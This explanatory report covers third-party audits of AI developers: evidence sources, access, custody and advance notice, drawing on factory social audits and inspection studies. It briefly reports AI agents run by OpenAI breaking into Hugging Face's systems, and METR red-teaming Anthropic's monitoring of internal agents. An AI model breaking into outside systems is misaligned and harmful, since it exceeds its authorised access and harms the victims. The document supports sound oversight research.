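# Third-party audits of AI developers: who supplies the evidence, who keeps it, and whether inspections are announced

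## What is a third-party audit of an AI developer, and where does its evidence come from?

A third-party audit of an AI developer is a check of the company's claims and practices, against stated criteria, by a body that is neither the company nor one of its customers. The developers are mainly those at the frontier, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies publish statements about how they test their models and what safeguards they apply, but outsiders can see little of the work behind those statements. An auditor examines that work, but the company has usually chosen, produced and stored most of the evidence. How far anyone should believe the result depends on how the auditor deals with the company's control over the evidence.

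### Audits, evaluations and verification

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit for any industry as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far an organisation, the auditee, meets the audit criteria. The criteria can be laws, contracts, industry standards or the auditee's own policies. Statements of fact count as audit evidence alongside records, but only if someone can verify them. In AI, assessors have often had to accept such statements without being able to verify them.

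ISO sorts audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, a company checks itself, as when a developer's own safety team tests its model. In a second-party audit, a customer or another interested party checks the company, as when a bank tests a model before buying it. In a third-party audit, an independent body does the checking, such as a certifier or government regulator. By this definition, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, is a third party. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" fits better than "audit" when a product team examines its own product.

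Verification and evaluation are easy to confuse with audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. It uses evaluation for any measurement or analysis of an AI system or the organisation behind it. Most people in the field use evaluation more narrowly, to mean a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes researchers giving a system questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. Testing whether a model can write working attack code, for example, is an evaluation. Confirming that the company ran this test before release, as it said it did, is verification. An audit would draw on both to judge whether the decision to release the model met the company's policy.

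The choice of criteria matters because a company's claims can be true but almost uninformative. Brundage and colleagues point out that there is little to gain from verifying a company's claim if it says only that it thought about safety before releasing a system, so they want auditors to apply outside standards as well. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* covers a narrower design, in which an outsider assesses whether a company follows its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it will manage severe risks. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), also narrower, has assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims.

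### From short tests to work inside companies

Until recently, most outside checks of AI developers were short evaluations. An outside group tested a model through an API, the interface through which software sends a model inputs and receives its outputs, and reported the results. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that assessors often had only days and seldom more than a few weeks, and that they rarely if ever saw training data or even basic documentation of how the company had trained the model. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* gives the main reason for going further, which is that the risks also depend on how developers use and govern their models internally, and tests through an external interface do not cover this.

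In an early attempt, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit then investigated at OpenAI for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). By September, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company for a period with access to its systems and staff. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls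 on every frontier company to do the same. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

### A claim that is hard to check

A company might claim that its staff never used a model internally before that model's safety review was complete. Nobody outside the company would have observed how staff used its models, and no number of compliant examples can prove the claim, because a single early use would make it false.

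A sceptic would first ask whether "model" includes checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) or variants without the usual safeguards, and whether it counts as use if an engineer tries the model on her own code for an afternoon. The sceptic would then want a complete list of the models that existed in the period, the dated sign-off for each review, and the log entry for the first query to each model. Records of computing power would help show whether the listed models account for all the work the company's machines did. The sceptic would also want to hear from somebody with no stake in the answer, and to know whether anyone could have edited the logs.

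A company may keep some of its riskiest systems for internal use only. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors might, by default, not know about these deployments.

### Four kinds of evidence

The items on the sceptic's list come from different hands, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

The weakest evidence is a company representation, a statement that the auditor accepts without checking it independently. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its own measurements were not misleading, so even METR's own results relied partly on OpenAI's word. A company attestation is a formal, signed representation on a specific point. In the example, it would be a letter from the head of safety confirming that no early use took place. The company has more to lose if a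 signed statement is false, but the auditor still has no new way to check it.

Another source of evidence is the records that the company made and keeps. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reproduces OpenAI's list for its embedded assessors, which includes model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation. Brundage and colleagues add board minutes, approval emails, request tickets and logs of how the company allocated its computing power. These records are stronger evidence than a letter to the auditor, because staff mostly wrote them at the time and not to persuade an auditor. For example, a request ticket could show that an engineer asked for access to a new model a week before the safety sign-off. But the company decides which tickets the auditor sees.

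An auditor can also generate evidence. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, ran its own evaluation of OpenAI's Astra model before release. NPR reported that OpenAI had agreed to five business days but SecureBio got four. Under a standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. In March 2026, according to METR's *Featured Research*, METR red-teamed Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents, playing the adversary to look for weaknesses. The developer has less chance to shape this evidence, though it still supplies the model or system being tested. Among the practical obstacles that evaluators face, Brundage and colleagues list providers that swap in a weaker model under heavy load without saying so. Even better tests of what a model can do would not show the date somebody first used it, so the auditor has to generate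 that evidence by querying the access logs directly or questioning staff.

Interviews are hard to classify as evidence. A manager who answers on the company's behalf is making a representation, while an engineer who mentions unprompted that her team had the model in May is closer to a witness. She is more likely to volunteer this if the company did not choose her for the interview.

The remaining evidence comes from outsiders. A cloud provider that rents machines to a developer has its own records of when those machines were busy. Former employees remember what they used and when. Customers with early access know when it began, and Hugging Face, as the victim of a break-in, could examine its own systems without asking OpenAI. The great advantage of such evidence is that the developer does not control it, but it is also incomplete. A cloud provider may know that thousands of chips ran all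 weekend without knowing what they were computing, and a former employee knows mainly about her own team. If a developer owns its data centres, there may be no cloud provider to ask.

An assessment usually draws on several of these sources. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, METR (2026) received API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering), a setup guide, and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR could make its own measurements through the API, but it relied on OpenAI's answers for matters that the API could not reveal.

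### Access, custody and notice

The value of an audit's evidence depends mostly on how much the auditor can see, who holds the records, and whether the company knows in advance when and how it will be tested.

Auditors can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the auditor sees only the model's outputs. Gray-box access adds some of the internals, such as the chain of thought or the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs. White-box access covers the whole model, including the weights, which are the numerical values it learned in training. Brundage and colleagues treat "outside-the-box" access as a separate category, which covers source code, training data, documentation, logs and other traces of the organisation's work. In the example, this outside-the-box material would be decisive, while the weights would be almost useless. OpenAI's assessors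 may see source code, but none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Those messages are among the more likely places for an engineer to mention that she has been trying out the new model.

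Data custody means control over where evidence is stored and who can change, delete or release it. Two tools limit the damage when the wrong party has custody. A chain of custody records who has held a piece of evidence from its creation to its use. A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect later changes or deletions, but it can't reveal what was never recorded. Because weights and source code are valuable to thieves, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors see sensitive material on the company's premises or on monitored devices. This makes deep access safer to grant, but it tends to leave the company with custody of the files.

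Notice is what the company knows about an inspection in advance. The company knows the date of an announced inspection, only a window of dates for a semi-announced one, and neither for an unannounced one. In AI testing before release, the company has so far set the schedule, and it is the testers who get short notice, often 10 to 14 days, as Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR. Notice also covers content, because a company that learns the test questions can train its model to do well on them. Companies often decline to promise not to train on evaluation data, as Brundage and colleagues report.

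Strength on one of these does not make up for weakness on another. An auditor who reads every access log may still learn little if the company's engineers could rewrite the logs and had three weeks' warning of the inspection. A log that an outside body has sealed from the first day does not help an auditor check a model that the company never connected to it.

### Four ways in which a company's account can be wrong

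A claim can be false without being a lie. The table lists four hypothetical cases in which the claim about early internal use is false, each for a different reason.

| What went wrong | In the example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error: the company took reasonable care and believes its account | The safety team signs off on 3 June, unaware that another team began to use the model on 1 June | A comparison of the two teams' dates |
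| Negligence: the company did not take the care that its claim implies | A policy forbids early use, nobody enforces it, and the company makes the claim without looking | A sample of past cases, and interviews with the people who should have checked |
| Selective disclosure: the company supplies true evidence and leaves out evidence that would change the conclusion | The auditor gets full and genuine logs for the main model, and nothing about a research variant that engineers used for weeks | A list of models that does not depend on the company's selection, or computing time that the listed models do not explain |
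| Deliberate deception: the company knowingly states a falsehood, or forges or destroys evidence | Someone backdates the sign-off, or deletes the log entries for early June | A copy of the record that the company could not alter, or a witness |

An audit can be good at catching errors and careless work but poor at catching selective disclosure and deception. Errors and careless work tend to leave contradictions in the files because nobody has removed them, and a competent reader with enough time has a fair chance of noticing. Selective disclosure leaves no contradictions in the files the auditor is given, so the auditor has to discover that something is missing. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. They note that it can arise without bad intent when an audit examines the company's most visible or best-behaved system, finds it well controlled, and readers assume the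 finding applies to the whole company. A deceiver makes the files agree with the false story, so reading them more carefully may only make the auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Negligence is not always easy to distinguish from worse conduct. A company that keeps no log of internal use because a log might embarrass it has been negligent, and arguably worse, but an auditor will rarely be able to prove which.

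Financial auditors have long distinguished error from fraud. Brundage and colleagues warn that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, yet the public tends to believe that a clean audit rules it out. On their four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels, which grades how much confidence an audit deserves, audits are supposed to catch negligence from the second level up, but selective disclosure about a company's systems and practices is listed only at the fourth, which they call infeasible today. In their view, an audit regime can either state openly that some kinds of deception are out of scope, or combine unusually deep access and much more demanding tests with strong deterrents against misrepresentation.

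## What have factory audits shown about evidence supplied by the audited firm?

Clothing brands and retailers have relied on private inspections of their suppliers' factories since about the late 1990s. These inspections, called social audits, check working conditions against a code of conduct, and much of their evidence comes from the factory. AI developers have undergone few comparable assessments, so researchers know far more about how factories mislead auditors than about how an AI company might do so.

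### How a social audit works

The buyer, usually a brand or retailer, makes compliance with the code a condition of doing business. It then sends its own staff to inspect the factory or hires an auditing firm. A factory may also seek an audit itself to be certified to a standard such as SA8000, a nonprofit's standard for working conditions. Either the buyer or the factory may pay. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed a large auditing firm's records and found that the supplier or an agent had paid for 56 per cent of audits. However, the buyer nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay.

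Audit visits are short. According to Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022), industry practice is at least one auditor-day (one auditor on site for one day) for a factory with fewer than 100 workers. One widely used programme allots five auditor-days to a factory with more than 2,000. The auditors walk through the premises, read payroll records, time sheets and identity documents, and interview managers and workers. They usually hold the interviews on site; in a 2020 survey of 250 fashion brands, only 10 per cent reported that their audits included interviews away from the factory. For each item on a checklist, the auditor records whether they found a violation.

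Factory auditors have no legal power to search. One auditor told LeBaron and Lister (*Benchmarking global supply chains*, 2015) that auditors cannot open a locked drawer, and that they can read a tax record but cannot find out whether the factory paid the tax. A former brand representative told Human Rights Watch that auditors with one or two days on site probably see only what management brings them. The audit report goes to whoever commissioned it, and workers and the public rarely see it.

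### Which evidence each deception corrupts

Some factories keep double books, showing auditors a false set of payroll and time records with higher wages and shorter hours than the real ones. *Hidden Harm* (2021), by Transparentem, a nonprofit that investigates supply chains, cites a 2010 finding by the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories for member brands. The association reported that 40 per cent of the suppliers it audited that year had presented fake wage records. Transparentem's own evidence came from interviews with workers at nearly 20 garment factories and spinning mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar. At one Indian manufacturer, outside auditors had missed a double-bookkeeping system that obscured working hours. It was found only when buyers commissioned a new audit in response to Transparentem's investigation. The manufacturer said it kept two sets of records in case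 its attendance system failed.

Some documents are false before the factory receives them. Young workers in India said that their employers, or the training centre that placed them in their jobs, had altered the birth dates on their identity documents. If a recruiter forges a card and the employer honestly believes it is real, an auditor who checks the employer's copy will make the same mistake.

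Asking for more evidence does not always help. The owner of two Malaysian factories requested videotaped interviews as proof that migrant workers had not paid recruiters for their jobs. Nearly all the Bangladeshi workers whom Transparentem interviewed there said that recruiters had forced them to lie on camera by threatening that they would otherwise lose their jobs and the money they had already paid, which for one worker was about $1,650. An auditor who asked for proof could have received one of these false recordings. A signed attestation from an AI company's employee is open to the same doubt if she fears losing her job.

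Coaching makes interviews with workers less reliable. Workers at one factory in Myanmar said that staff told them to deny working on Sundays. A few workers at another said that managers paid them between two and six times the daily minimum wage for answers that helped the factory pass its audit. Workers may also lie without a bribe, because they can lose their jobs if the factory fails an audit and loses orders. A freelance auditor told Human Rights Watch that when workers deny doing any overtime, the auditor asks whether they visited the pagoda on Sunday. Coached workers are less likely to have prepared an answer to that question.

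When factories hide workers, auditors get a false view of the site and cannot choose those workers for interviews. At one Indian mill, several workers said that managers locked everyone under 18 in a room until the auditors left. In Myanmar, young workers who lived too far away to go home during an audit sometimes waited under container trucks parked in the street. Factories can also use objects to mislead auditors. Workers at a Malaysian factory had keys to the lockers that held their passports, but several told Transparentem that they could not use them freely, and a few said that the keys were there to fool auditors.

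If a factory uses an undeclared subcontractor, an audit can miss the worst conditions even when every record, interview and observation at the inspected site is genuine. LeBaron and Lister report that factories can move production to a shadow company before a scheduled audit. The most exploited workers tend to be employed by labour agencies, several steps removed from the main workforce, and may not appear on any of the books the auditor reads. According to research that Transparentem cites, some consultants have taken auditors to a "show factory" instead of the one they had come to inspect. The AI counterpart of an undeclared subcontractor is a model that the developer leaves off its list of models.

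Nobody knows how common falsified evidence and coached workers are. Sarosh Kuruvilla of Cornell University examined more than 40,000 factory audits in 12 countries and judged that 45 per cent relied on unreliable or falsified information. In a 2018 survey of 203 auditors, 40 per cent reported meeting workers who seemed to have been coached. Transparentem cites both figures. Its own interviews are a poor guide to frequency because its investigators did not ask all workers the same questions and many interviews did not cover audits. Several manufacturers denied Transparentem's findings. The interviews' strength is that investigators held them away from the workplace and without the employer's knowledge, which few auditors do.

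After Transparentem reported under-age work in Myanmar, buyers commissioned audits of every factory it had investigated there, and none found a current worker younger than 18. One company nevertheless told Transparentem that a section of one factory had "probably" employed casual workers as young as 15 before the audit. The factories may have dismissed the young workers by the time of the audits or hidden them again, and the audit results are consistent with either explanation.

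Audits can also miss abuse when nobody has forged or hidden anything. ELEVATE, a large auditing firm, surveyed workers in Bangladesh through a mobile app, and 30 per cent said they had witnessed or experienced sexual harassment. In India, 28 per cent reported experiencing it, yet only 0.8 per cent of the firm's audits there detected inhumane treatment, a category that includes sexual harassment. Human Rights Watch compares the two Indian figures, although one is a share of workers and the other a share of audits. But an auditor needs only one credible case to record a finding, so unless harassment was concentrated in a few factories, the share of audits that detected it should have been higher than the share of workers who reported it.

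### Two factories that had passed

In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified that it met the SA8000 standard. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of the victims. Short and colleagues point out that both clearly violated the standard. An auditor can see whether an exit is locked during the visit, but not whether it is locked at other times. One auditing expert told Human Rights Watch that the consultants who prepare factories for audits will, among other things, unlock certain doors beforehand.

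Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed several garment suppliers, collapsed in 2013 and killed about 1,100 workers. According to LeBaron and Lister, it had passed a compliance audit months earlier. The checklist may have been as much at fault as the evidence. The auditing firm that Short and colleagues studied used a checklist with 28 safety items, which covered emergency preparedness, fire, toilets and the work floor but had no heading for the building's structure. An auditor could complete such a list correctly and still pass a building that was about to collapse. Under intense public pressure, many retailers then signed the Bangladesh Accord, a legally binding agreement to pay for repairs.

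Campaigners later brought one complaint against RINA Services, an Italian certification firm, over Ali Enterprises, and another about an audit report by the German firm TÜV Rheinland on a Rana Plaza factory.

### What nearly 17,000 audits show about auditors

Short and colleagues looked for patterns in 16,795 ordinary audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. One of the world's largest social auditing companies conducted all the audits and provided the data on condition of anonymity. About 70 per cent of the audits were in China, and garments were the most common industry. The researchers counted only types of violation that, according to the company, auditors interpret the same way everywhere, such as breaches of rules on child labour, working hours, minimum wages and safety. They left out categories such as the right to organise. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

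To separate the auditors' influence from the factories', the researchers compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories, such as their industry, do not affect the results. They used a Poisson regression, a model for counts of events, and also adjusted for the year, the size of the audit team, the number of earlier audits and whether the factory had notice. Managers at the auditing firm said they assigned staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. If so, they were not systematically sending the strictest auditors to the worst factories.

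| Feature of the audit | Difference in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer (about 0.3 per audit) |
| One more training course, for the best-trained member of the team | About 2% more (0.14) |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more (0.35) |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more (just over 0.4) |
| Supplier or agent paid, compared with buyer | 8% fewer (about 0.6) |

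The predicted count also rose with experience, from 6.1 violations when the longest-serving team member had two years at the firm to 6.7 at six years, and then levelled off. Graduate degrees made no detectable difference.

Short and colleagues suggest reasons for these patterns but could not test them. Returning auditors may look again at what they noticed last time, or may have become friendly with managers. Auditors said in interviews that female workers, who are the majority in many of these factories, talk more openly to female auditors.

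The effects of repeat auditors and of training shrink and lose statistical significance when the analysis includes only teams of two or more, or when it leaves out each factory's first audit. The effect of supplier payment holds in both checks, as do the differences between all-male teams and other teams.

The study's main limitation is that nobody observed the true conditions in the factories, so a team that records more violations may be more thorough or may just be fussier about trivial ones. Who paid for the audit was also not randomly assigned. Interviewees said that the buyer's choice of who should pay was unrelated to how well a factory behaved, but the researchers could not rule out hidden differences and called for randomised experiments. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, described in a later section, had already tested a change in who pays.

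Comparing auditors only with each other also leaves out the violations that every auditor misses. If a mill locks up its youngest workers whenever any team arrives, no report will include the violation, regardless of who conducts the audit or pays for it. The effects in the table are small, but they measure how much auditors differ, and the violations that all of them miss could be far more numerous.

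The same difficulty affects the study's most encouraging finding, that violations fell over successive audits. Factories averaged 9.1 violations at their first audit in the data, 6.6 at the second and 5.0 at the fourth. The decline is smaller after the statistical adjustments, but it remains. Factories may have fixed what the auditors found, or they may have learned what to hide. Nike's experience supports the second explanation. Richard Locke of MIT analysed its audit programme between 2001 and 2005 and found that conditions at almost 80 per cent of suppliers stayed the same or got worse. Nike later wrote that monitoring often "only reinforces a pattern of hiding problems", in a report that LeBaron and Lister quote.

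### Whose interests the audit serves

The 8 per cent difference suggests that buyers should pay for audits, though evidence from inside auditing firms suggests this may be only a partial remedy. Human Rights Watch interviewed 20 current or former auditors, most with over a decade of experience, as well as industry representatives and garment workers. Several auditors said that pressure was worse when the supplier chose and paid them. The owner of one auditing firm said suppliers had asked whether his auditors were strict or flexible, and had hinted that a flexible firm would get 50 or 100 more audits.

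Buyers also applied pressure. An auditor in Myanmar reported more than 20 findings on a factory that supplied a Japanese brand. Her supervisor sent the report back with nine, telling her that the brand wanted the factory to pass. Another auditor found a factory giving workers pregnancy tests, and the lead auditor told him to put this in an email and keep it out of the report. Brands had paid for both audits.

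In both cases the auditors obtained good evidence, but their own firms later removed it. Readers of the Myanmar report could not have known that most of the findings were missing. Selective disclosure can therefore happen after the evidence has left the factory, and better access to records would not have prevented it in these cases.

LeBaron and Lister argue that many audit systems are ineffective by design and help companies avoid stricter regulation. In their account, audits protect the buyers, who need to reassure consumers and governments without giving up cheap and rapid production. Buyers decide when an audit takes place, who carries it out, how much it covers and what the public learns. An audit in the quiet season is less likely to find illegal workers than one in the rush before Christmas. Audits mostly stop at the direct suppliers, although abuse is more likely further down the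 chain. Confidentiality clauses bind the auditors, so companies can publish overall compliance percentages without saying what was wrong or where. Because the set of audited factories changes from year to year, those percentages do not show whether any one factory has improved.

LeBaron and Lister make a good case that buyers control the process, but their evidence that buyers intend it to fail is thinner. It includes 25 interviews, which they call illustrative. Many of the failures they describe can be explained without anyone having planned them, because audit firms compete on price. An auditing expert asked Human Rights Watch why a supplier would choose a firm that takes three days when another will do the job in one. Short and colleagues also found that audits record more violations when the buyer pays, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that buyers want auditors to find nothing.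 Perhaps buyers want to know about some problems but not others.

An AI developer that commissions an assessment of itself has the supplier's reasons to want a pass and much of the buyer's control over timing, scope and publication.

### What social audits do find

A buyer on another continent can learn a lot from social audits, which find an average of nine violations on a factory's first audit. The checklists work well for visible problems that nobody has tried to hide, such as missing first-aid supplies or unmarked aisles. They work less well for problems that workers have to disclose. Human Rights Watch cites an analysis of 21,041 audits between 2011 and 2017 that found few recorded cases of forced labour, discrimination or harassment, possibly because one- or two-day visits leave no time for detailed conversations.

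Although Transparentem found evidence of deception, it calls social audits a crucial tool and wants buyers to improve them. One of its cases shows how much the method matters. Two audits examined the same worksite, which had about 1,500 to 2,000 workers. In the first, a company's own auditors and someone from a local nonprofit interviewed 135 workers in four hours and found no major problems. Even with three people interviewing separately, that would be about five minutes per worker. In the second, auditors from an ethical trade consultancy interviewed 210 workers over two and a half days, with individual interviews averaging 30 minutes, and found several major problems. This is a single site, and the teams differed in more than the time they spent, but the workers and managers were presumably much the same.

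Audits have also led to improvements where somebody acted on the findings. At the Indian manufacturers that Transparentem had investigated, follow-up audits found weak age checks, and one company agreed to move some workers under 18 to lighter duties without overtime. Apple, which has reported on abusive recruitment fees among its suppliers, says it secured $17 million in refunds between 2008 and 2014. But an auditor can only recommend changes, and buyers often do not want to pay for them. When Transparentem found signs of forced labour at eight Malaysian factories, 34 of the 46 brands it contacted agreed to work on a remedy, but only eight contributed money to repay the workers.

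The audit firm ELEVATE acknowledged in 2019 that social audits are not designed to capture forced labour and harassment, and its app lets workers report problems without facing an auditor on the factory floor. Impactt, another audit firm, says that the usual samples of workers are too small to reveal recruitment fees. To check ages, Transparentem recommends that auditors ask when a worker left school or how old her siblings are, since a worker who has memorised a false birth date may not have worked out matching answers. Short and colleagues suggest rotating auditors regularly and giving them more training, both of which are fairly cheap.

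Deeper investigations cost much more. One expert told Human Rights Watch about an investigation of an Asian manufacturer that took 100 staff days, covered several factories and dormitories, and included forensic work and off-site interviews. Investigators found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. He said such investigations are rare and happen when a scandal reaches the front pages or the United States threatens to ban imports.

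## Does it matter whether an inspection is announced?

Some of the tricks that factories play on social auditors, such as hiding under-age workers or unlocking the fire exits for a day, work only if managers know that an auditor is coming. Researchers have found a large difference between announced and unannounced visits in food plants, but little or none in hospitals and nursing homes. This is probably because auditees differ in what they can change before the inspectors arrive and in how much they stand to gain by changing it.

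### What an auditee can do with the time

Advance notice helps an auditee deceive an inspector only if the auditee can hide or fix the problem before the inspector arrives. Staff can clear a blocked exit in minutes, but they can't replace a missing year of laboratory tests in two weeks without forging the results.

In an invented example, a regulator oversees 200 factories, each of which breaks one rule. In 100 of them, managers store solvent beside the production line and would need three days to move it out of sight. The other 100 have shipped goods without a required safety test, and their customers hold permanent records that show this. Each year the regulator inspects half of each group, and its inspectors find four out of five breaches that haven't been hidden.

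| Breach | Found with two weeks' notice | Found with no notice |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent in the wrong place (three days to hide) | 0 of 50 inspected | 40 of 50 inspected |
| Untested goods (permanent records elsewhere) | 40 of 50 inspected | 40 of 50 inspected |

The yearly chance of catching a breach is the inspection rate multiplied by the chance that the inspector spots it, which here is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent. For the solvent, two days' notice would work as well as none, but three or more days' notice reduces that chance to zero. For the untested goods, the length of notice makes no difference.

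The comparison changes if each unannounced visit needs two inspectors instead of one. The same staff could then visit only 25 factories in each group. They would find 20 cases of misplaced solvent and 20 of untested goods, the same total of 40 breaches as with two weeks' notice. A regulator that worried mainly about untested goods would do better to give notice and make more visits.

Some real factories would move the solvent for good instead of hiding it. Their workers would be safer, even though the inspector would have nothing to record.

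Records kept by somebody else can make a breach hard to hide even when an inspection is announced. With a day's notice, engineers can delete their own log of early use of an AI model, but two weeks may not be enough to hide that use if a cloud provider also has a record of it.

### Food plants in Finland

The clearest sign that notice matters comes from Finland. *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* (Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén, 2022) analysed official records from 757 meat, fish and dairy plants between 2016 and 2019. Finnish inspectors grade each item from A (excellent) to D (poor), and the lowest grade becomes the overall grade. A C or D means something impairs food safety or misleads consumers. The study's comparison of announced and unannounced visits includes only planned inspections of plants that had received an A or B at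 their previous inspection.

About 7 per cent of the 2,929 announced inspections ended in a C or D, against 16 per cent of the 828 unannounced ones. The gap varied by item.

| Item | C or D when announced | C or D when unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| Hygiene in food storage | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Cleanliness and order of the premises | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Maintenance of the premises | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| The plant's own sampling and tests | 2.4% | 5.3% |

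This roughly fits the mechanism. The gap was eight- or ninefold for storeroom tidiness, which staff can fix in an afternoon, but only about twofold for samples that staff should have taken earlier and cannot go back and take. Maintenance problems fit less well, because they were three times as common on unannounced visits even though repairs usually take longer than cleaning. Kosola and colleagues suspect that some owners know about such problems and put up with them to save money, while others do not understand the risk.

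The unannounced visits were not chosen at random, so inspectors may have made more of them to plants they already distrusted. The researchers could not test whether the differences were statistically significant, because the same plants appear in the data repeatedly. Some of the most striking ratios are based on only a handful of cases. Poor grades for work clothing were nearly eight times as common on unannounced visits, but that amounts to about five inspections against two. In dairies, the top grade was about as common on unannounced visits as on announced ones.

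European Union law requires food inspections to be unannounced unless advance warning is necessary. In the Finnish data, only 22 per cent of inspections were unannounced.

### Hospitals and nursing homes

A randomised trial in Denmark found no such gap. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, recruited 23 of the country's 30 public hospitals for visits by accreditation surveyors, who check whether a hospital meets national standards. Every hospital was given a date when the surveyors would report to its managers, and was led to expect the survey in the two days before. The surveyors came then at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12, which were chosen at random.

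A doctor and a nurse spent two days at each hospital checking its wards against 113 indicators covering organisation, the patient's path through care, and safety. Hospitals given notice fully met the standard in 96.5 per cent of 7,683 measurements, and those inspected unannounced did so in 96.0 per cent of 8,519. The difference could easily be chance, as the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.5 percentage points worse for the unannounced hospitals to 1.3 points better. That rules out a gap as large as Finland's in these hospitals, but failures could still have been up to about 70 per cent more common on unannounced visits.

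The trial's main weakness is that the hospitals had little to lose. They agreed to take part on the understanding that their results would not be published or affect their accreditation. Managers who expected a visit may therefore have done nothing to prepare, though Ehlers and colleagues could not confirm that any hospital had chosen this. If so, the trial compared two groups of hospitals that were behaving normally. An auditee that could lose its licence or its customers has a much stronger reason to prepare when warned. Ehlers and colleagues mention an Australian pilot in which more organisations would have failed a short-notice survey than had failed their previous one.

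The evidence from Dutch nursing homes is more mixed. *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013) describes an exploratory study in which inspectors visited homes unannounced and later returned for an announced visit. The unannounced visits did not reveal more risks, or different ones, but they gave inspectors a better view of the care that residents received. The announced visits were better for judging how the home was organised and whether it had the conditions for good care. Homes had a chance to fix problems before the announced visit, which should have made the unannounced visits reveal more risks, so the lack of a difference is some evidence against a large effect. A literature search for earlier comparisons, also part of the study, found only three relevant articles.

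Accreditation surveys of hospitals in the United States are unannounced. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared about 245,000 admissions in survey weeks with 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after. The patients were on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and were admitted to 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012.

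Of the patients admitted in survey weeks, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, which would mean roughly 300 fewer deaths if the surveys caused it. In major teaching hospitals the adjusted gap was 0.38 points. The researchers found no detectable change in the rates of a common hospital infection or the other safety problems they tracked. The research team suggests in Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School news article, that staff under observation were more vigilant in general, rather than better at the particular things inspectors check.

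Barnett and colleagues did not compare announced with unannounced surveys, so their result cannot show which kind finds more. But it does suggest that even staff who had no warning worked differently once the surveyors arrived. An inspector who wants to know about an ordinary week therefore needs records from before the visit as well as watching people work.

### Drug plants abroad

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories around the world that make drugs for American patients, and for years it gave advance notice mainly to the foreign ones. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that inspections in the United States were almost always unannounced, while FDA told foreign plants up to 12 weeks ahead. A plant can use that time to repair equipment and retrain staff as well as tidy up.

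FDA first tried short-notice inspections in India, where it cut the notice to one business day or less between January 2014 and August 2015. A trade article, *Congressional Scrutiny on FDA's Foreign Inspection Program puts Pressure on Agency*, credits the programme with exposing significant problems. However, GAO reported in 2022 that FDA ended the programme partly because it had started it without a sufficient protocol or criteria for judging the results. It is therefore hard to know how many of those problems an announced inspection would have missed.

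A better-designed pilot began in India and China in March 2022. FDA plans about 250 unannounced inspections and 250 announced ones, and will compare their costs and findings. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), plants in the announced group get at least eight weeks' notice. Plants in the "unannounced" group can get up to 72 hours' notice, although some get less than an hour. Seventy-two hours would be long enough to hide the solvent in the invented example, so the pilot may understate what inspectors would find if they gave no notice.

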